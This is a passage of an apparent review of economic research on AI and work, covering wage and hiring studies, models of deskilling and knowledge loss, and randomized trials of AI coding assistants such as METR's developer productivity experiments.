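Braverman's example of numerical control resembles the inventory clerks' case, since the technology removed the machinist's expertise from the job and opened it to lower-paid operators. An occupation can also go through both changes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe how Amazon's inventory systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work. An undercover worker said in 2013, "we don't think for ourselves". If robots now replace many of these workers, the remaining jobs may become more technical and better paid.

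To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the wording of task descriptions, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks contain rare words specific to a particular field. "Elasticity" suggests economics, for instance, whereas "pernicious" is rare but could come from almost any field. They scored the task descriptions in US government job guides from 1977 and 2018, and used a language model to identify which tasks had disappeared, remained or been added. For example, dispatchers had lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, while proofreaders had lost the simple task of placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board.

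Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a one standard deviation rise in expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages. A 10% increase in the number of tasks was separately associated with about 3% higher wages. Employment tended to fall in occupations where expertise rose, but to grow in those where the number of tasks grew. Together, the wage and employment results are more persuasive than the wage result alone, because an ordinary fall in demand for an occupation would reduce both its wages and its employment.

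But changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that the other factors left unexplained. The measure also ranks some occupations oddly. It puts dental assistants well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much, and it underrates executives because the guides describe their work in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

The explanation for falling employment also has a gap. If every accounting clerk already had to be able to do the hardest task, removing the easy ones disqualifies nobody. Fewer people qualify only if weaker clerks had previously got by on the easy work, or if employers add harder tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall, that more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. The prediction in lecture slides from MIT (2026) is more cautious. When an occupation loses a quarter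 of its tasks and those tasks are inexpert, wages rise but employment may fall or stay flat.

### Tasks whose qualities multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly spoils the whole. For example, a good letter cannot make up for a bad decision on a claim. (An O-ring was the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*.) In the model, the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines do not do.

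Suppose an assessor has one hour to decide a claim and write the letter. The quality of each task equals the share of the hour she spends on it, and the quality of the overall result is the product of the two. Her best result alone is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that writes letters of quality 0.3 would raise the result to 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, even though her own letters are better, because she could spend the whole hour on the decision. If it were free, any machine that writes letters of quality above 0.25 would be worth having.

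Comparing the machine with the person one task at a time therefore gives the wrong answer, and it can also mislead a company deciding how many machines to buy. With three tasks and no machines, the assessor's result is one third cubed, or about 0.04. One machine of quality 0.5 raises the result to 0.125, and two raise it to 0.25. If each machine costs the equivalent of 0.1, the company loses money by buying one but gains by buying two. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve gradually.

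Partial automation can raise the worker's income because a better machine makes her time on the remaining task more valuable. In the two-task example, an hour spent on the decision produces 0.3 when the letters have quality 0.3, and 0.8 when they have quality 0.8. How much of that increase reaches her pay depends on her employer and on who else could do the work.

However, the same calculation can favour automating the decision. If the company could buy a machine that decided claims at quality 0.9, it would get a better result, 0.9, by using the machine for claims and leaving her the letters. She might earn more than before, even though the machine had displaced her judgement about claims. Bainbridge's operators were likewise left with the tasks the designer could not automate.

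Many researchers use an exposure index, which adds up how much of each job AI could do, to identify the jobs at risk. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, because automating some tasks can make the others more valuable. The employment studies that follow mostly rely on these indices, so an "exposed" job is one where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks, whether or not anyone has used it to replace a worker.

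### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, with no sign of widespread job loss.

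Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young people arose because firms hired fewer of them for exposed jobs, not because firms lost or dismissed more of those they had.

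This seems at odds with the bicycle model, in which people with the least implementation skill gain most from a tool. But the model describes one worker at a time, so it leaves out how one worker's use of a tool affects demand for others. Even if AI lets beginners produce more, firms may hire fewer of them because experienced staff can get implementation from an AI system instead.

Data on how people use AI fit that explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with its AI model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Where working with the AI was more common, growth among workers aged 41 to 49 was about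 2 points higher. But these labels describe conversations, and a worker who hands over a task may still check the result carefully.

Wages give the models less support. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts higher pay for the remaining workers if AI mainly removed inexpert tasks, and lower pay but more employment if it mainly removed expert ones. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects may cancel out, or that wages adjust slowly. ADP's base pay figures also omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The payroll data do not show which tasks AI removed, so the theory could fit almost any change in wages.

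How much of the hiring gap AI caused is also uncertain. Exposed jobs for young people boomed in the first months of the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which leaves 17 to explain. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changes the estimate.

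Adjusting for education makes more difference. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 points to 9. In another set of firms it falls from 19 to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They point out that this adjustment might remove part of AI's real effect, since AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. It might equally remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

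ADP's clients are not typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two estimates are much closer in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The decline in those industries is therefore easier to believe than a 19% shortfall across the whole economy.

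### Danish records of who adopted AI

An exposure index cannot show whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) check this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among similar ones that had not.

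Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. People's tasks had changed more than their pay or hours. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may help explain why recorded hours did not fall.

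Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their hiring of young people any more than other workplaces. This is the best evidence against reading the American figures to mean simply that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors.

This comparison of adopters with non-adopters does not rule out every effect of AI. Even at workplaces without any AI initiative, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work, so the comparison is between more and less use. It would also miss cases where a firm hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve, or because a competitor has used AI to take some of its business. The records end in December 2024, eighteen months before the American ones, and mainly concern chatbots. Agents that carry out whole tasks could have a different effect.

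Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. AI may have given them access to expertise they lacked, which would fit Autor and Thompson's model of what happens when software takes over expert tasks. But ambitious people may be quicker both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

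### Call centres

Customer service is among the kinds of work most exposed to automation, and the figures are mixed. The number of US customer service representatives has fallen by just under 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The decline began in 2024, as AI was spreading.

By contrast, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, May 2026) reported that overseas call-centre employment was still rising fast. In the Philippines, it nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The two trends may be connected, since American companies can move customer service to cheaper countries. But figures for only 2016 and 2025 cannot show whether growth in the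 Philippines slowed after 2023.

Employment also depends on demand. If AI lets each agent handle a quarter more calls, a company needs 20% fewer agents for the same number of calls. But if cheaper service also leads customers to make a quarter more calls, the company needs as many agents as before. So a rise in employment would not rule out that AI had replaced some work.

Layoffs would be a poor measure of the change. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that between 30% and 45% of US contact-centre staff leave each year. At that rate, employers could shrink the workforce by 4% in less than two months just by not replacing people who leave. People who would have applied for those jobs lose out, but they do not appear on any company's payroll.

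### Different kinds of work behind the same payroll

Payroll records can be identical at companies that use AI differently or not at all. Suppose three insurance companies each go from ten claims assessors to eight and keep pay the same. At the first, the remaining assessors use AI to read the files but still decide every claim. At the second, they sign whatever the AI proposes. The third has no AI and stopped hiring because business was slow.

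Records of AI adoption, like the Danish ones, would help identify the company that has no AI. They would be more convincing if companies had received AI in random order, since firms that choose to adopt it may already be growing or in trouble. Even then, the records could not distinguish assessors who decide claims from those who only sign them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see how often assessors overturn a wrong proposal.

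Wages are also a poor guide to how well the eight assessors could work without the AI. Employers mostly pay for performance with the AI, so wages can hold steady for years while unaided skill declines, as long as the AI keeps working.

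## Economic models of how skill wears away with use

The models of wages and hiring explain what a skill is worth but take the worker's skill as given. An assessor who passes most of her files to an AI assistant practises less, and after a few years she may be less skilled. Several theoretical papers from 2026 model that loss. They show what would follow if people learned, forgot and made choices in certain ways. The size of the effects depends on numbers that the economists mostly picked for illustration.

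### Output that rises and then falls

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a manager who decides what share *u* of a worker's job goes through AI. The worker's skill, *S*, is what she would produce without AI, so it is also her unaided performance. With AI, her output is

*y* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*.

The first part is the work she still does herself. In the second part, *α* is the gain AI would bring to anyone, and *β* measures the gain that grows with the user's skill. Drafting reports from a template has a high *α* and a low *β*, because a senior partner gets little more out of the AI than a first-year associate. Client strategy has a low *α* and a high *β*, because the AI contributes little unless the consultant knows what to ask. The *γ* term reduces the gain from each further use of AI, on the assumption that people hand over the easiest tasks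 first.

Skill changes at a yearly rate of

*κ*[*P*(1 − *u*) − *S*],

where *P* is the worker's potential, the most skill she could reach, and *κ* sets how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill stops changing once it equals *P*(1 − *u*). A worker who uses AI for half of her job therefore ends up with half her potential skill.

In the simplest case *β* is 1, so AI adds the same amount for a novice as for an expert, and output is *S* + *αu* − *γu*². Suppose *P* and *γ* are also 1, *κ* is 0.3, and the manager discounts the future at a rate *δ* of 10% a year. Handing over more of the job eventually lowers skill by the same amount, but the loss is gradual, so the manager counts it at only *κ*/(*δ* + *κ*) = 0.75 of its full size. The manager therefore adopts AI if *α* is above 0.75, and chooses *u* = (*α* − 0.75)/2.

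In the long run, the worker loses *u* of her skill and gains *αu* − *u*² from the AI, so her output is higher than before only if *α* − *u* is more than 1. At the *u* the manager chooses, this requires *α* to be above 1.25. When *α* is between 0.75 and 1.25, the manager adopts AI but output ends up lower than before. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss.

If *α* is 1, for example, the manager puts 12.5% of the job through AI, with these results:

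| Years after adoption | Skill (output without AI) | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 1.00 | – |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Long run | 0.875 | 0.98 |

A manager who foresees this still adopts AI, because the gains come before the losses. Discounted at 10% a year, the worker's output is worth 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, so warning managers about deskilling would not change their decision. The problem comes from impatience. If *δ* were close to zero, both thresholds would be close to 1, and there would be almost no range in which adoption lowered long-run output.

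The final shortfall in output is less than 2%, and it takes almost seven years to appear. Unaided performance falls much more, by 12.5%, and the decline starts immediately.

### When the loss becomes a trap

Steady-state loss can be worth accepting for a worker who chooses it herself, since she gives up later output for earlier output. Caosun and Aral call it the augmentation trap when someone else chooses the level of AI use and the worker is worse off, by her own reckoning, than she would have been without AI.

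Suppose the manager expects to move on in about three years, which corresponds to a discount rate of 33%, while the worker looks about ten years ahead and discounts at 10%. With the same tool, the manager now assigns 26% of the job to AI. Output jumps to 1.19 but later settles at 0.93. Discounted at the worker's rate, this is worth 9.97 to her, compared with 10 without AI and 10.16 if she had chosen the level of use herself.

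A trap can also arise when the worker and manager are equally patient, if the worker values her skill for reasons that the manager ignores. She may need it to find another job, or like understanding her work. In the example where the manager discounts at 10%, the worker is worse off if the value to her of a unit of skill outside the job is more than about a sixth of what it produces in the job. Caosun and Aral expect an engineer in a city with many employers to resist deskilling more than one in a company town, because the engineer in the city can take the skill elsewhere.

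These calculations treat the worker's output as her income. Most employees' pay does not follow their output so closely, and an assessor on a fixed salary would gain little from the years of higher output. Her employer would get most of the early gain and, if she stayed, most of the later loss. She would feel the loss when she applied for a job that tested her without the assistant.

Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how skilled the team is several years later. They also suggest having law associates write their own analysis before seeing the AI's. This lowers *α*, since the AI saves less time, but raises *β*, since the final document depends more on what the associate knows. A manager with a three-year horizon has little reason to accept that trade-off.

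### Experts and novices

When *β* is above 1, experts gain more from AI than novices and use it more. Their loss of skill corrects itself, because an expert who loses skill gains less from AI, uses it less and recovers. When *β* is below 1, novices gain the most and use AI the most, so they practise least and come to need it more. Caosun and Aral argue that this feedback can be strong enough to split a workforce permanently.

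In their example job, all workers have the same AI tool and a potential skill of 5, *α* is 2.5, *β* is 0.3 and learning is slow. A worker whose skill starts below about 1.67 eventually loses all of it and produces 1.5, entirely from the AI. A worker who starts above that level stops using AI and reaches 5.

However, the figure of 1.67 in the April 2026 version of the paper results from a manager maximising output at every moment and giving no weight to future skill. A manager who discounted future output at the example's rate of 10% a year would not choose this path for a novice. A novice who starts with a skill of 1 and practises without AI has a discounted output of 30, compared with about 17 on the path to zero. At least in this example, then, the split depends on the manager being short-sighted, whereas even a fully informed manager would accept steady-state loss.

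Neither *α* nor *β* can be observed directly. As a rough check, Caosun and Aral propose comparing how much experienced and junior staff use AI on the same task. Heavier use by experienced staff suggests that the tool rewards skill, and heavier use by juniors suggests that it replaces skill.

### Better assistance and lower output

In that model somebody sets the level of AI use, whereas *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets workers choose how much effort to make as the assistant improves. Effort, skill and AI all contribute to the result, and workers stop adding effort when more is not worth the trouble. A better assistant therefore leads to less effort. At any fixed level of skill, output still stays the same or rises. But workers also build their skills through effort, and those skills fade without it.

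Suppose unskilled workers produce 10 units a day and skilled workers 18, and that half the workforce is skilled, so the average is 14. When the assistant improves, skilled workers produce 20, but unskilled workers still produce 10 because they cut their effort enough to offset the improvement. As they try less, fewer of them become skilled, and the skilled share falls to a quarter. The average drops to 12.5, although neither group's output has fallen. This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

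The result holds only if skill responds strongly to effort and fades quickly. Aouad and colleagues think this is more likely for new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, than for basic ones that people rarely forget. With only two levels of skill, output rises, falls and then rises again as the assistant improves. The second rise occurs because people eventually stop trying altogether, so their effort can't fall any further.

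They also describe a fall in output that involves no loss of skill. For example, an AI system might complete a job worth 1 with some probability and otherwise fail entirely. The worker can guarantee the result by doing the job herself, at a cost to her of 0.45, but she has to decide before she knows whether the AI has worked. If the AI works 50% of the time, her effort adds 0.5 on average, so she does the job and output is 1. If it works 60% of the time, her effort adds only 0.4, so she leaves the job to the AI and average output falls to 0.6. She is slightly better off, with 0.6 instead of 0.55, but the customer gets worse service even though the AI is more reliable.

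That fall disappears if she can inspect the AI's work and step in only when it fails. But the ability to inspect probably depends on skill. When Aouad and colleagues add this to the model, skilled workers notice failures, work to repair them and stay skilled, while unskilled workers cannot tell good output from bad and stop trying. Under some conditions, most workers are then near the top or bottom of the skill range at any time, though individuals can still move between the two, unlike in Caosun and Aral's example.

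Aouad and colleagues assume in most of the paper that workers ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. In an extension with two skill levels, they find that output can also fall when workers consider this effect, although unskilled workers then try harder.

### Skill as insurance

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Involving a worker in a task while the AI is working lowers output today, because her contribution worsens the AI's result. The company may still involve her so that somebody can take over when the AI fails. This is Bainbridge's problem of the operator who must step in, from the employer's perspective.

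Singh and colleagues separate an AI's reliability, how often it works, from its capability, how good it is when it does, because the two affect the value of workers' skill differently. Suppose the AI completes 80% of tasks correctly when it works, a worker alone completes 40%, and the AI is unavailable 10% of the time. The average success rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%. Training that raised the worker's rate to 60% would add 2 percentage points to that average. If the AI were unavailable only 1% of the time, the same training would add 0.2 points. Raising the AI's rate from 80% to 90% would not change the value of the training. For a company whose workers cannot leave, only better reliability weakens the case for maintaining their skill.

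Such a company involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train to the point where they could take over. It has no reason to train anyone beyond that point.

The pattern can reverse when workers are free to change employer. In the main version of the model, companies all pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering jobs in which people learn. These jobs attract skilled workers most, because additional skill raises their future pay by more. Companies also lose less by involving skilled workers, who are closer to the AI's standard. A more capable AI then leads companies to involve workers more, because there is more to learn from working with it.

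But workers who join a company to build skill can also take that skill elsewhere. If workers care little about what a job teaches, companies invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave. In one numerical example with two identical companies, one trains its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other trains nobody, later hires from the same pool of workers and earns 7.73.

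Two of the model's assumptions make skill look less valuable than Bainbridge thought it was. The first is that a failure leaves the worker to do an ordinary task alone, rather than handle an emergency. The second is that a worker who is already as good as the AI loses no skill, however rarely she practises. If experts also lose skill without practice, a company that relied on them as its fallback would be less protected than the model implies.

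### A shared stock of knowledge

In the models discussed so far, lost practice harms a worker or a company. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), it harms people who were not involved. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about a disease and specific knowledge about her patient. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about both, and what she learns about the disease eventually reaches other doctors. But she studies the case for her patient's sake, so the benefit to everyone else doesn't affect how hard she works.

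An AI system that gives accurate advice about individual patients therefore reduces a doctor's effort. Her decision to do less is sensible, and her patient is no worse off, but she adds less to general knowledge, so the next generation of doctors inherits less of it. In this model, specific facts about a patient are useless without general knowledge to interpret them, so the next generation also has less reason to study.

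Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is high when errors are small. Each period, people's learning adds an amount *L*, and the world then changes, which makes some old knowledge obsolete. If the change adds a variance of 0.05, then

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *L*) + 0.05.

With *L* = 1, a stock of 4 stays constant, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice halves *L*, the stock shrinks towards 2.9. It would fall further in the full model, because *L* declines as general knowledge does.

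How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% drop in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4%, which is a very strong response, general knowledge can vanish entirely, and it always does once AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy. This is the "knowledge collapse" of the paper's title. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory years of training make effort less responsive to rewards in medicine.

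When the response is weaker, general knowledge shrinks but doesn't vanish. More accurate advice still eventually makes people worse off on average, because improving already good advice helps less and less, while losing knowledge does more harm as the stock gets smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate to restore the incentive to learn. In their model, better ways of pooling what people discover always help, and they don't require anyone to give up good advice.

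Nobody in this model loses a skill, because each generation lives for one period and starts afresh. The people in each generation are also identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out the older people whom human societies rely on to pass on what they know. Anthropologists have found that about a third of adult women in every population they studied were past childbearing age and still productive. Senior doctors and engineers who teach do so for the sake of their students or their reputation, and AI advice about an individual case does not remove that motive.

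The objection is mathematically correct. If teachers always contributed 0.2 to *L*, a fifth of the original amount, knowledge would settle at about 1.9 instead of falling to zero, even if everyone else stopped learning. Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar result in an extension where AI systems generate some general knowledge. But 1.9 is less than half of the original 4, so these teachers would prevent a collapse but not a large decline.

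The people who teach a skill must first learn it themselves. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a company with junior and senior staff, in which juniors become senior only by practising on work that AI does not cover. As AI covers more, juniors have less work to practise on. In the main scenario, the company loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of senior staff, and the loss reaches 9% by 2050. Those dates should not be taken as forecasts, because Catrinescu had no measured rate at which AI systems absorb senior staff's knowledge. The order of events is more plausible, because a company can rely for years on experts it trained earlier.

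There is some evidence that people share less knowledge publicly than they used to. Programmers once posted over 200,000 new questions a month on the website Stack Overflow, whose answers helped to train early language models. Catrinescu reports that they posted 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, though. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead may also learn just as much, but they leave nothing for others to read.

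A more serious doubt is about the basic model's assumption that AI gives advice on individual cases but adds no new general knowledge. This is hard to maintain because, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note, AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. If AI adds enough to general knowledge, that knowledge could grow even as human effort falls.

### How much practice AI use displaces

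Caosun and Aral's result depends most on the assumption that AI use displaces practice one for one. An assessor who decides a claim before comparing her decision with the AI's has used the AI without giving up much practice. If only half of AI use displaces practice, and the other numbers stay as they were in the case where *α* is 1, both thresholds halve, to 0.375 and 0.625. *α* is then well above the range in which output ends up lower. The manager puts 31% of the job through AI, and skill falls to 0.84, lower than it did with one-for-one displacement, but output settles at 1.06, so there is no long-run loss.

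The model also leaves out the practice that workers get from using AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a programmer who writes less code may get better at designing systems or judging AI-written code, and that AI can teach. A worker could then lose the skill the model tracks yet become more capable overall.

The lost skill may no longer be needed if AI improves enough. The model holds *α* fixed, although output takes nearly seven years to fall below its old level and AI systems improve much faster than that. If *α* rose from 1 to 1.3 in that time, long-run output would be slightly above 1 despite a larger loss of skill. Even with better AI, however, people tend to check a familiar system less carefully, which lowers *β*, and somebody may still have to take over when it fails.

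Short studies can't easily measure how much practice AI displaces. The assessor's unaided letters scored 70 before she had the assistant and 60 six months later. If she used it on every claim, the model with *κ* = 0.3 and full displacement predicts almost exactly that fall. So does a model in which she forgets twice as fast but only half of her AI use displaces practice, because she still thinks through many of the claims. After six months, the two predictions differ by less than a point. If nothing else changed, her score would eventually fall to zero in the first model and level off at 35 in the second.

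## Experiments with the assistant present

Randomized trials that last an afternoon or a few weeks can show whether people work faster or better while the assistant is available, but not how quickly a skill fades. Many of the speed trials involve programmers, and many of the judgement trials involve doctors. AI models improve every year, so the model used in each trial matters.

### Experienced developers in familiar code

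METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in which AI slowed people down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

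Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. On the other 110 tasks, developers could not use generative AI. They defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several small ones.

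Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, while economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues treat their explanations for the slowdown as tentative, because the trial was too small to separate 21 possible causes.

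Sixteen people are also a small sample for claims about programmers in general. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects vary between medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long, even with the same models. A slowdown would still be more likely than a speedup, with a probability between 66% and 79%.

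### A follow-up that developers avoided

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, submitting over 800 tasks in total. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so AI may have made no difference to either group.

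METR (2026) thinks AI probably did help developers more by then, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. The main problem is that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

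Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on half of them and 50% on the rest. Her true average saving is 27.5%, but if she submits only the first half, the trial's estimate will be 5%.

Other problems made the figures less reliable without clearly biasing them in one direction. People who used agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, and then did not know how much time to report. Some also said the quality of their work on a given task depended on whether they used AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, so the finished work was not always comparable.

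TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, which fits the idea that the missing tasks were the ones AI helps most. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large contrast. TFD also made a deliberately generous estimate of about 20%, which assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown gains near the top of the observed range.

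Even a perfect measure of time saved would not show how much more valuable someone's work had become. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR separates the speedup on tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. For example, a report might take a developer ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, but be worth only two hours of her time. She would not have written it by hand. With AI she writes it ten times faster, but the net gain is worth only one hour of her time.

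### The Copilot trials

Earlier trials had found large gains. In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types and at the time ran on OpenAI's Codex model. Everyone had to write a simple web server, the program that returns a page when a browser asks for one. The server did not have to handle real network traffic, and it was finished when it passed twelve tests that the programmers could see.

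Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it, with a confidence interval for the reduction from 21% to 89%. The averages cover only people who finished, 35 in each group, and the trial did not measure code quality beyond the twelve tests. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

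Cui and colleagues then ran experiments with Copilot in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and Margondai and colleagues note that juniors gained most. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reports the results as 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. The estimates are imprecise, partly because not everyone followed their assignment, and developers can also produce more pull requests by splitting their changes into smaller pieces.

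The Copilot of 2022 was much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it sped programmers up while the later model slowed them down. The trials' results probably differ because of the work and the people. If a programmer can use 44% of the AI's attempts, asking it to do a step that takes her 10 minutes by hand saves her an average of 4.4 minutes of work. She loses time overall if prompting, waiting and checking take longer than that. A newcomer who needs 30 minutes for the same step can spend up to 13 minutes on prompting, waiting and checking before losing time.

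A toy web server also makes the AI's job easier. The AI's training data probably contain many similar programs, so more of its suggestions are right, and the tests make it quick to check them. In a large, old project, a change has to fit unwritten conventions, and other maintainers review it strictly. The developers in METR's first trial had a knowledge of those conventions that the AI lacked. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies, which concludes that AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on the type of task, the developer's experience and how well the developer knows the code.

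### Felt and measured speed

The developers in METR's first trial predicted reasonably well how long a task would take, both with and without AI (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the difference AI made. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe it would have taken 149 minutes by hand. She cannot check this, because she did the task only once.

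The programmers in the Copilot trial, by contrast, underestimated how much the tool had helped them, estimating that it had made them 35% more productive. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average answer when Peng and colleagues asked how much it would have helped them. In METR's trial, too, the developers' estimate afterwards (20%) was close to their forecast (24%). People in both trials seem to have reported what they expected of the tool more than what it had done for them. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

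Physicians show the same problem as programmers. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI software to draft their notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but the savings they perceived had no overall association with the changes in their recorded time. This is a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, such as those in METR (2026), a survey in which technical workers said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

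### Speed with the models of 2026

If developers refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

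Participants in this design could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But this means the pilot cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The task also had a single measurable target, so it was more like the toy web server than like maintaining a million lines of code.

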